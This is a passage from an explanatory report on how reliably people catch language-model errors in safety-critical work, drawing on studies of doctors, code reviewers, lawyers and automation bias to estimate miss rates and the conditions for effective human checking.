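Engineers could keep most of the benefit by doing their own analysis first and then asking the model what they missed. Alexander accepts that generative AI may be useful in this kind of work, but urges great caution. His objection is strongest when the model replaces the engineers' discussion, and weak when the model formats the results or checks cross-references.

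### Checking a calculation and checking a hazard list

The difference between correcting an output and finding what it lacks shows up in a small example from *AI as Consumer and Participant*. Ji gave the language model Claude a sample requirement that a vehicle stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The model objected that this was physically impossible. An engineer can check the objection with the formula for constant braking, where *v* is the speed in metres per second and *d* is the stopping distance:

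*a* = *v*² / (2*d*) = 27.8² / 20 ≈ 38.6 m/s²

That is about 3.9 times the acceleration due to gravity, more than ordinary tyres can provide on any road. The check takes a minute, doesn't require trusting the model, and would also have exposed an arithmetic mistake.

Suppose a model drafts a hazard list for a robot that helps elderly people at home. It lists 20 hazards, including a collision, a dropped kettle and a battery fire, and the reviewer confirms that all 20 are real. Siddique defines the quality of such an analysis as the number of safety issues it identifies divided by the number that exist. The list scores 100% if there are 20 issues and 50% if there are 40. The reviewer cannot work out the score by checking the 20 entries, because they do not know how many safety issues exist.

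The draft may also make it harder to think of the hazards it omits. Siddique suggests that a list organised around mechanical failures and collisions leads engineers to look for more of the same. They might then overlook a resident with dementia who does not understand the robot's warning light. Engineers also tend to verify the listed hazards rather than search for new ones, because verifying a list has a clear end. He estimates that reviewers spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying the model's entries. An engineer who thinks of a new hazard may also doubt it because the model left it out.

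Siddique draws on research into automation bias for these mechanisms, but his paper reports no experiment and the percentages are his own estimates. The point about omissions does not depend on those estimates. Ji's scheme makes a named person responsible for every statement in the record, but that responsibility does not cover hazards that nobody wrote down.

A structured method can make some omissions visible. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines each control action, such as "raise the arm", and considers four ways it could be unsafe: the controller does not give the command, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Ten control actions produce a grid of 40 boxes, and a reviewer can easily see an empty one. But a full grid does not show that the robot has only ten control actions, or that the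 entry in each box covers every kind of user.

### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs something independent of the model's answer to check it against. For the braking requirement this is a law of physics, and for a quotation it is the original document. For a hazard list, the best available reference is usually an analysis that other engineers completed before seeing the model's draft. A reviewer who has only the draft can judge whether it sounds reasonable, but training makes the model good at producing text that sounds reasonable. The model's explanation of its own answer is not an independent reference, because it may repeat the mistake.

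The reviewer also needs enough time to use that reference. If a proper comparison takes ten minutes and the schedule allows two, there is no time for most of it. The organisation should set the time by trying the task, not by reducing the old schedule by the promised saving.

Reviewers need expertise relevant to the question they are checking. In Siddique's example, an unexpected arm movement by a robot is a minor problem in a supervised factory cell, a serious one in a rehabilitation clinic and a critical one in the home of a person with dementia. A specialist who knows every clause of the robot standard might still misjudge the severity in such a home without experience of that setting. The organisation may need two or three reviewers to cover the standards, the machinery and the place of use.

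A reviewer must have the authority to reject the output, and the project must have another way to get the work done. If a rejection delays the product by a month and the project manager can overrule it, the reviewer has a strong reason to ask for small edits instead.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to detect the errors from the material provided. A reviewer can spot a wrong dose by checking it against the patient's weight and the prescribing guide, but someone who reads only a summary can't tell that it omits an allergy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tries to expose more errors by instructing a model to give a confidence level and reasons for each hazard, flag anything it has inferred, and mark every cited standard for verification. The instructions also forbid it to present an analysis as ready for certification. These labels can direct a reviewer to weak entries, but the model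 writes them, so they may be wrong too, and they can't flag a hazard that the model has left out.

Even when an organisation meets all five conditions, a reviewer can still overlook mistakes. The conditions make an effective check possible, but the organisation can only learn how often the check succeeds by measuring it. Siddique therefore wants assessors to qualify the whole workflow, including what people see and when they see it, instead of the tool alone.

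### Where the argument holds

In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) offer a grid for deciding how much control a use needs. It combines four levels of autonomy, from a model that improves an engineer's own text to one that acts without supervision, with three levels of impact if the output is wrong. A model that helps with low-impact documentation needs only normal quality management and a plausibility check by a person. A highly autonomous model that affects safety needs comprehensive validation and a fallback as well as the possibility of human oversight.

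The grid leaves out how easy the output is to check. A drafted test script and a drafted hazard list could have the same autonomy and impact, although the script is far easier to verify. Thomas and Wagner add "artifact observability" to autonomy and impact in their classification, which could help to separate such cases. The examples below differ in the same way:

| Output | What the checker can compare it with | The error that is hardest to see |
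|---|---|---|
| Source code | Requirements and test results | Behaviour that no requirement or test covers |
| Hazard list | A separate analysis, if one exists | A missing hazard |
| Drug dose | Prescribing guide and patient's records | A wrong dose based on a fact missing from the records |
| Summary of patient notes | The full notes | An omitted fact |
| Vehicle command | The driver's intention and the road | A wrong action that looks normal until it is too late |

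In engineering use, checking can make certifying the model unnecessary if the output is code, a calculation or a test that goes through the full existing process. Checking works even better for a mathematical proof, because a small program can check every step. For hazard analyses and safety arguments, reading the model's draft is not enough. Engineers need to do their own analysis and treat the model's version as an extra source of ideas.

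How easily a qualified person can check a model's advice depends on the advice. Suppose a model proposes 800 mg of a drug for a child who weighs 16 kg, and the prescribing guide gives 5 mg per kilogram. A doctor who multiplies the child's weight by the guide's dose gets 80 mg and rejects the suggestion. A summary of 300 pages of notes is harder to check, because the doctor would have to read the notes to find out what the summary omits, and then would not need the summary. The integrator can make a partial check easier by linking each statement to its source page, but the links won't reveal an allergy that the summary omits.

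In operational use, the model's output takes effect without a person checking it first. Alexander gives treatment control in healthcare and spoken instructions to a car as examples of this direct control. He warns that both could be extremely dangerous, because safety would depend on a technology with almost none of the guarantees that safety-critical software normally has. A driver who grabs the wheel after the car makes a wrong turn is recovering from an error, and may have a second or less to do it. Asking the driver to confirm each command would restore the check, but it would reduce the model to an adviser and be useless for anything urgent.

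## How often do people catch a model's errors?

A checker with enough time, expertise and authority can still approve a wrong answer. To measure the miss rate, researchers need to give checkers outputs already known to be wrong and count how many they approve.

An accuracy score can't replace the miss rate, which is the share of a model's errors that its checker fails to catch. If a model is right 95 times in 100 and its checker approves everything, the two together are 95% accurate and the miss rate is 100%. A checker who finds and corrects half of the errors cuts the miss rate to 50% but raises accuracy to only 97.5%.

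Some researchers plant errors in otherwise good outputs so that every participant faces the same mistakes. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so other researchers ask the model questions with known answers and wait for it to make mistakes. Records from ordinary work are more realistic, but they don't include errors that nobody noticed.

### Automation bias before chatbots

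Researchers measured automation bias long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance on machines to how people divide their attention.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale for suspected cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI program had suggested a grade for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct 20% of the time, the middle group 25% and the most experienced group 45%.

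Experience helped, but even the experts got more than half of these images wrong. The study did not involve a language model, and the advice was only a grade on a scale, whereas a language model usually also gives reasons for its answer.

### Replies to patients

Many American clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor then edits and sends each reply. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, simulated this task with 20 practising primary care doctors. Each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error.

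Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports how often 20 doctors noticed the errors in four faulty AI-generated drafts. The average doctor missed 66.6% of them, and only one doctor caught all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only five noticed the one involving a sick child.

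Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the message and left the error in. An organisation that counts edits as proof of careful review would have counted those messages as carefully reviewed, even though they still contained the error.

The doctors liked the tool. Ninety per cent said they trusted it, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

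The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the same doctors would have made when writing their own replies. The sample is also small. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 41% to 85%. The patients were also invented, so the doctors didn't know them and couldn't phone them.

Staff in real clinics also ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. An unused draft can't pass on its errors, but the miss rate still matters for the drafts that people use, and a hospital that wants to save time will try to get staff to use more of them.

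### Wrong diagnoses with a trained audience

Training should help if doctors miss errors because they don't know how language models fail. Qazi, Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial of doctors who had already completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They describe the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and report the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

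The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
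|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the faulty advice in the three cases that contained it. If both groups did equally well on the cases with good advice, the second group's average of 76.1% implies that it diagnosed about 62% of the faulty cases correctly and about 38% wrongly, compared with 9.5% wrong in the group with unaltered advice. The true error rate in the faulty cases would be lower than 38% if bad advice in one case made the doctors distrust good advice in another.

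Even the 38% figure includes doctors who never looked at the advice, so it isn't quite a miss rate. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model. If the other 30% were unaffected, the errors misled those who consulted it in roughly four out of ten faulty cases.

Unlike Biro and colleagues, Qazi and colleagues had a proper comparison group, so the difference between the groups is strong evidence that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses. Extreme time pressure probably doesn't explain the errors, since the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

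### When the doctor already has the right answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used errors a model made on its own instead of planted ones. The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches medical texts and answers with links to its sources. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They gave their own answer first, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change theirs.

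This order showed how the advice affected each decision. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17, or 35%.

That figure leaves out the doctors who were wrong to begin with. The study's counts imply 44 further decisions in which both the doctor and CORA were wrong, and all 44 ended in a wrong answer. Altogether, 61 of the 92 decisions with wrong advice (66%) ended in a wrong answer. Some of those doctors may have kept their own wrong answer rather than accepting CORA's, but in either case the doctor's review didn't prevent a wrong answer.

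Despite this, the assistant helped on average:

| | Right before seeing CORA | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 736 decisions | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| CORA was right (644 decisions) | 73% | 90% |
| CORA was wrong (92 decisions) | 52% | 34% |

The last two rows follow from the published counts. They show that a tool can raise average accuracy and still make people worse at handling its errors. If the doctors' behaviour stayed the same, a model that was right only 54% of the time would still raise their average accuracy.

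Doctors who had the right answer gave it up in 15 of 23 decisions when they judged that at least one of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Linking an answer to a source should make checking easier, but readers may still not notice when the source fails to support the answer.

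The doctors also rejected good advice. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they failed to adopt the correct answer in 36% of decisions. Making them more sceptical could therefore reduce the benefit they get from CORA.

These doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, an advantage most reviewers lack. Each question also had only one right answer. The wrong answers came from Llama-4 Scout, a model with published weights that newer models have overtaken. A stronger model would make fewer errors, but they might be harder to spot.

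### Errors left in clinical notes

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note for the patient's file. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study of three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. Of these notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. The largest group of failures involved missing or wrong information about allergies and medication. Two of the scribes described a physical examination in notes of telephone calls.

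These errors are in drafts that no doctor has reviewed yet. If doctors missed two-thirds of them, the share missed in Biro and colleagues' study, about one signed note in five would still contain a failure. But a doctor who has just spoken to the patient may remember that no examination took place, so that miss rate may not apply here.

Several studies of AI scribes in use recorded what doctors noticed, so they can't show what share of errors doctors missed. A doctor may report few errors because the scribe made few or because the doctor read carelessly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 doctors created 7,545 notes with a scribe and rated 356 of them for errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined drafts from 200 consultations and found that doctors most often edited clinical facts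 such as test orders, symptoms and prescriptions. Of 141 British family doctors in the survey *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation.

The most encouraging figure comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in their sentence, and a reader can spot those without remembering the consultation. A language model's errors usually read well, so they are harder to spot this way.

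Fox and colleagues cite three published audits of scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. They report that the doctors in the patient-message study caught about a quarter to a third of both missing and wrong facts, although missing facts might seem much harder to notice. That comparison is weak because the study used only four planted errors. The doctors also had the patient's message to compare the draft with.

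Language models used as checkers detect added or altered facts better than omissions. Fox and colleagues removed known facts from notes and asked models to tell each damaged note from its intact version. The eight basic set-ups scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts. Two better methods, which listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, still flagged only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

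Notes written by clinicians also contain errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of consultations, and every one differed materially from its transcript. The standard was strict, since a doctor may reasonably leave out a detail. Even so, a fair trial of an AI scribe should compare the signed notes it helped produce with signed notes that clinicians wrote themselves, not with a perfect record.

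### Reviewing code that a model wrote

Software teams usually review a change before adding it to the shared code. A developer submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague comments on it, approves it or sends it back. These steps leave detailed records, so there is far more data on how much people review than on how many faults they find.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The company roughly reached the goal ten months later. Review did not keep up:

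| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and reviewers approved most of the extra pull requests without comment.

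Skipped reviews count as misses for the process as a whole. If people review a share *c* of the changes and miss a share *m* of the faults in what they review, the share of faults that gets past them is

1 − *c*(1 − *m*)

Suppose reviewers miss half of the faults they could find (*m* = 50%). If coverage falls from 89% to 68%, the overall share of faults missed rises from about 56% to 66%, even if each review is as good as before. He et al. could not measure *m*, so the 50% is only an illustration.

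The share of changes that undid an earlier change, called reverts, stayed flat or fell slightly. This looks reassuring, but the revert rate depends on three other numbers. If *d* is the share of submitted changes with a fault and *f* is the share of missed faults that someone later notices and undoes, the revert rate is roughly

*r* = *d* × *m* × *f*

If 4% of changes are faulty (*d*), people miss half of those faults, and they later notice and undo half of the ones they missed, then 1% of all changes are reverted. If the miss rate rises to 80%, the revert rate still stays at 1% if the share of faulty changes falls to 2.5%, or if that share stays at 4% but people notice and undo only about 31% of the missed faults.

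A flat revert rate is therefore good evidence against a sudden, large rise in obvious faults. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code soon after merging a change labelled as AI-written. But they say that both measures miss defects and incidents, and that they can't rule out a loss of quality. The company sells customer-support software, where users quickly notice many faults, whereas a fault in a plant's emergency shutdown code could go unnoticed until the first emergency.

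Evidence from other projects is mixed on whether people review AI-written code less than other code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same authors. None of these figures measures whether the reviewers found the faults.

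*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions of people coding with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the code took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anybody could have edited another person's profile. The other found problems by asking the assistant whether there were any more. The remaining 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

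Twelve out of 14 people is 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 57% to 98%. This is the share of people, not of flaws, and some of those people never looked. The result fits an earlier experiment cited in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The paper also cites a benchmark in which attackers could exploit roughly half of the server programs that worked correctly. Those programs would have passed ordinary functional tests, so a reviewer who relied on the tests would also have missed the flaws.

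### Invented court cases

Lawyers have repeatedly signed documents that cite cases a language model made up. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with six invented cases. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and the other signed the brief without checking it. The opposing side discovered the problem when it could not find the cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented material, and the database had several hundred entries by the end of 2025.

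Lawyers have filed false citations produced by a model, even though a citation takes only a minute to look up and a false one may lead to a fine and public embarrassment. If qualified people sign without checking when the check is this easy, a signature on a hazard analysis is weak evidence that anyone checked it.

The database doesn't show how often lawyers miss invented citations, because nobody knows how many they found and deleted before filing, or how many neither they nor the courts caught. A thousand known cases could mean that lawyers miss most invented citations or hardly any.

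### When people and models do better together

People can miss many of a model's errors and still do better with it than without it. The doctors who used CORA improved by almost 12 percentage points. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports another trial, which compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI system that reads tissue images. Of 5,264 assisted readings, 477 changed from wrong to right and 32 became worse. Twelve met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the system's error.

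Those 32 readings are 0.6% of the total, which includes all the readings in which the system was right and there was nothing to catch. Calculating the miss rate would require the number of readings in which the system was wrong. The system is also not a language model, and it works on a narrow task with a checkable answer.

Trials with language models are less consistent. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the improvement over conventional resources was not statistically significant, although the model alone did well. In a later trial, doctors using a language model made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with a model than with conventional resources,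 whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not clearly beat the model working alone.

The CORA study shows the same pattern. CORA's advice was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), while the doctors who used it were right in 82.6%. They corrected some of its errors but overruled its correct advice more often.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did worse on decisions, such as classifying an image, than on creating content. They tended to outperform both the person and the AI when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. The experiments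 dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so most did not use language models like today's.

The last finding is uncomfortable for integrators because a person is most useful as a checker when they are better at the task than the model, and models are improving quickly. But a model that is better on average can still make errors that a less accurate person would catch, so removing the person does not necessarily make the system safer. Average accuracy isn't enough to decide whether to remove them, because a safety claim depends on the dangerous errors.

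### Miss rates by task

| Task | Type of error | Share missed | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing replies to patients (Biro and colleagues) | Planted factual errors and missed emergencies | 67% | Faulty drafts in which the doctor left the error |
| Answering skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) | The model's own wrong answers | 35% | Right answers that doctors gave up after wrong advice |
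| The same | The same | 66% | All decisions with wrong advice that ended in a wrong answer |
| Diagnosing written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | Planted errors in the advice | About 38% (estimate) | Faulty cases that ended in a wrong first-choice diagnosis |
| Correcting speech-recognition notes (O´Kane and colleagues) | Clinically significant transcription errors | About 12% (estimate) | Share of the problem that remained after review |
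| Coding with an assistant (*From Preventive to Reactive*) | Security flaws that nobody pointed out | 86% | Participants who caught none |
| Grading mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | Planted wrong grades, not from a language model | 55–80% | Images with a wrong suggestion that ended in a wrong grade |
| Signing AI-scribe notes | Missing or invented facts | Unknown | The studies of everyday use count errors that doctors noticed |
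| Reviewing code at work | All faults | Unknown | Records show reviews and reverts, not missed faults |
| Filing court documents | Invented cases | Unknown | Nobody knows how many false citations lawyers removed |

The percentages can't be used to rank these tasks because they measure different things. The first row counts drafts, the coding row counts people, and several others count wrong decisions, including some that people would have made without any advice. The two figures of about two-thirds are close by coincidence, since one comes from editing a text and the other from choosing between fixed answers.

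The share of faulty outputs also differed: 22% for the patient messages, 50% for one group in the diagnosis trial and 12.5% for CORA. All are far higher than an integrator would accept from a model in a safety-critical product. People may become less watchful when errors are rare, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this had already begun among the doctors they studied. If so, people could miss a larger share of a better model's errors, though the model could still be safer overall because it would make fewer of them.

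None of these studies tested engineers reviewing a hazard analysis or safety argument that a model had drafted, so Graydon and Lehman's question about how well people supervise such a model remains unanswered.

Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the method that Fox and colleagues used for clinical notes. They would take a finished hazard analysis, remove hazards that an expert team had found, and ask other engineers to review what was left. They would have to remove the hazards carefully, because traces may remain in the requirements or the test plan. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks.

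The studies also did not cover pilots checking a model's advice in flight, operators following its instructions during a plant emergency, mechanics using it to plan aircraft repairs, or drivers supervising a car that acts on its output. People in these settings may have less time than the doctors did, and may have no right answer to compare against. The miss rate used in a safety case for one of these settings would need to be measured in its own experiment, with the people, time limits and kinds of error of the real task.

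## What makes human checking more reliable, and how much safety credit can it earn?

Careful, well-qualified reviewers can still miss a third or more of a model's errors. Psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in airport screeners, radiologists and plant operators long before language models were in use. They found several causes, some of which get worse as the machine gets better. Safety engineers also have ways to estimate how often a human check fails, and rules that limit how far a safety argument may rely on that check.

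### People miss more errors when errors are rare

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided more quickly that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

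At those rates, people checking 10,000 pictures would miss 350 tools when tools are common and 30 when they are rare. The number of tools falls fiftyfold, but the number of misses falls only about twelvefold.

According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, observers who seldom see a target seem to become more reluctant to report one and quicker to stop looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attribute most missed rare targets to drifting attention. Other researchers have argued that observers often see the target but answer too fast. Their evidence is that observers can catch their mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.

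The effect also depends on how rare each kind of target is. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. Players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item and, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the one kind of error that can kill a patient turns up once in several thousand of a model's drafts, a reviewer might similarly miss it while catching most wrong dates, and an average miss rate would hide the difference.

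Professionals are affected too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and others in which drivers were more likely to miss road hazards when hazards became rare.

Searching a picture for a hidden tool is a different task from deciding whether a dose is right, so the 30% figure does not apply to people who review text. But people can also decide quickly or lose attention when they read. If readers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, the experiments on doctors, in which errors were common, understate the share that reviewers would miss from a model that errs once in 500 answers.

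### Fluent mistakes, short checks and fading skills

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, described most of the other causes. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

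A language model's draft with a wrong dose usually reads as well as one with the correct dose, so the reviewer gets no cue to slow down.

Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to supervise a computer that makes decisions faster than they can and takes more factors into account. The person can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the organisation uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the job, she wrote, the person monitoring it has "an impossible task".

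A heavy workload makes this worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a computer aid reduced overall system performance because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Parasuraman and Riley, in a review of how people use and misuse automation, list workload and machine reliability among the factors that affect monitoring. A reviewer given twice as many drafts in the same working day has to read each one faster or leave some unread.

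Even a reviewer with enough time cannot stay alert indefinitely. Bainbridge refers to experiments in which highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Plants used to make operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise tick a box beside each paragraph without taking in what it says.

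Reviewers also need to know the current state of the work. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer who receives a finished hazard analysis has not had this preparation and doesn't know which assumptions changed last week.

Finally, people lose skills that they do not use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, but after months of only watching, they may overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Knowledge that is rarely used also becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would lack their skills. The same could happen in hazard analysis. Today's reviewers learned the work by doing it, but an engineer who joins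 in 2026 may only ever edit drafts.

### A better model can have a worse checker

These mechanisms connect the checker's performance to the model's. If a model produces *N* outputs, a share *p* of them are wrong, and the checker misses a share *m* of the wrong ones, the expected number of errors that reach use is

*E* = *N* × *p* × *m*

When an integrator upgrades to a more accurate model, *p* falls but *m* may rise, because the reviewer has more reason to trust the model and less practice at correcting it. The remaining errors may also be more subtle.

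Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of 10,000 outputs and its reviewers miss 30% of the errors, so 60 get through. If a new version halves the error rate but the miss rate rises to 70%, 70 errors get through and the upgrade has made the process less safe. This can't happen if the new error rate is below 30% of the old one, because fewer than 60 errors would get through even if the reviewers caught none.

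The integrator therefore has to measure the miss rate again for each new version of the model, even if the people and the procedure are the same.

Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get less practice than those who deal with frequent alarms.

### Judging first, and finding the source independently

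A reviewer who works out an answer before seeing the model's can compare the two, but may still abandon their own. Doctors using the medical assistant CORA answered first, and when CORA was wrong, they still gave up 35% of their correct answers.

An organisation could get more from the same procedure by recording the first answer and sending every disagreement to another expert. CORA gave wrong advice in 92 decisions, and the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of them. In 48 of the 92, the doctor's first answer was right and therefore differed from CORA's, so at least those 48 would have gone to the other expert. About 170 decisions in which CORA was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong would also have gone to the other expert. That expert would have had to settle roughly three decisions in ten, and would have made some mistakes too.

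Judging first also keeps the reviewer in practice, but it takes about as long as doing the work without the model. An organisation might reserve it for a sample of outputs or for the most dangerous ones.

Requiring a source check helps only if the reviewer finds the right source independently. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course by Kelly and Boring (2009) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), includes an accident from November 1991. A physicist about to give a cancer patient radiation treatment picked up another patient's chart and entered its settings into the machine. He and a doctor then compared the machine's printout with the same wrong chart, so the two matched.

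They discovered the mistake after treatment had begun, when an observer asked how long it would last. The doctor said about 90 seconds, and the physicist said more than 400. The doctor's expectation revealed an error that the formal check could not, but the patient still received an unintended dose to the lips.

A link that a model places beside its answer can mislead in the same way. If the model has summarised the wrong patient's notes, the link will lead to those notes and the summary will match them. It would be safer for the reviewer to find the record by the patient's name and date of birth before opening the summary.

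### Planting errors to measure and train reviewers

An organisation can mix known errors into the normal work and count how many the reviewers catch. This is the most direct way to measure the miss rate in a real process, and it may also counter reviewers' tendency to miss more errors when errors are rare.

Evidence for the second benefit is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and other colleagues tried to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together, forcing slower answers, and adding more common targets. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

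*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve cancer detection over the existing safeguard of having two people read each image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* is more encouraging, but an employer could hardly give skilled reviewers false feedback for years without losing their trust.

Bainbridge warned that if designers artificially increase a computer's failure rate to keep the operator alert, the operator will stop trusting the computer. An organisation that plants errors for reviewers to find can reduce this risk by telling them it does so and by revealing each error soon after the review. It must also make sure that no planted error reaches a patient or a product.

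The statistics for measuring how often reviewers miss errors are the same as for testing the model. If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, we can say with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 10%. If they miss 30 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate runs from about 21% to 40%. Each kind of dangerous error needs its own sample, because reviewers may catch one kind and miss another.

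Planting errors can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. If a model makes 20 errors in 10,000 outputs and the organisation plants another 200, reviewers meet an error in about one output in 45 instead of one in 500. They may catch a larger share of errors just because errors are more common. If so, the measured rate applies only while planting continues at the same frequency.

### Confidence displays and automated critics

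Some products mark statements that the model is less sure about, or have a second model critique the draft. Both methods direct reviewers to particular passages, which can help if those passages tend to contain real errors.

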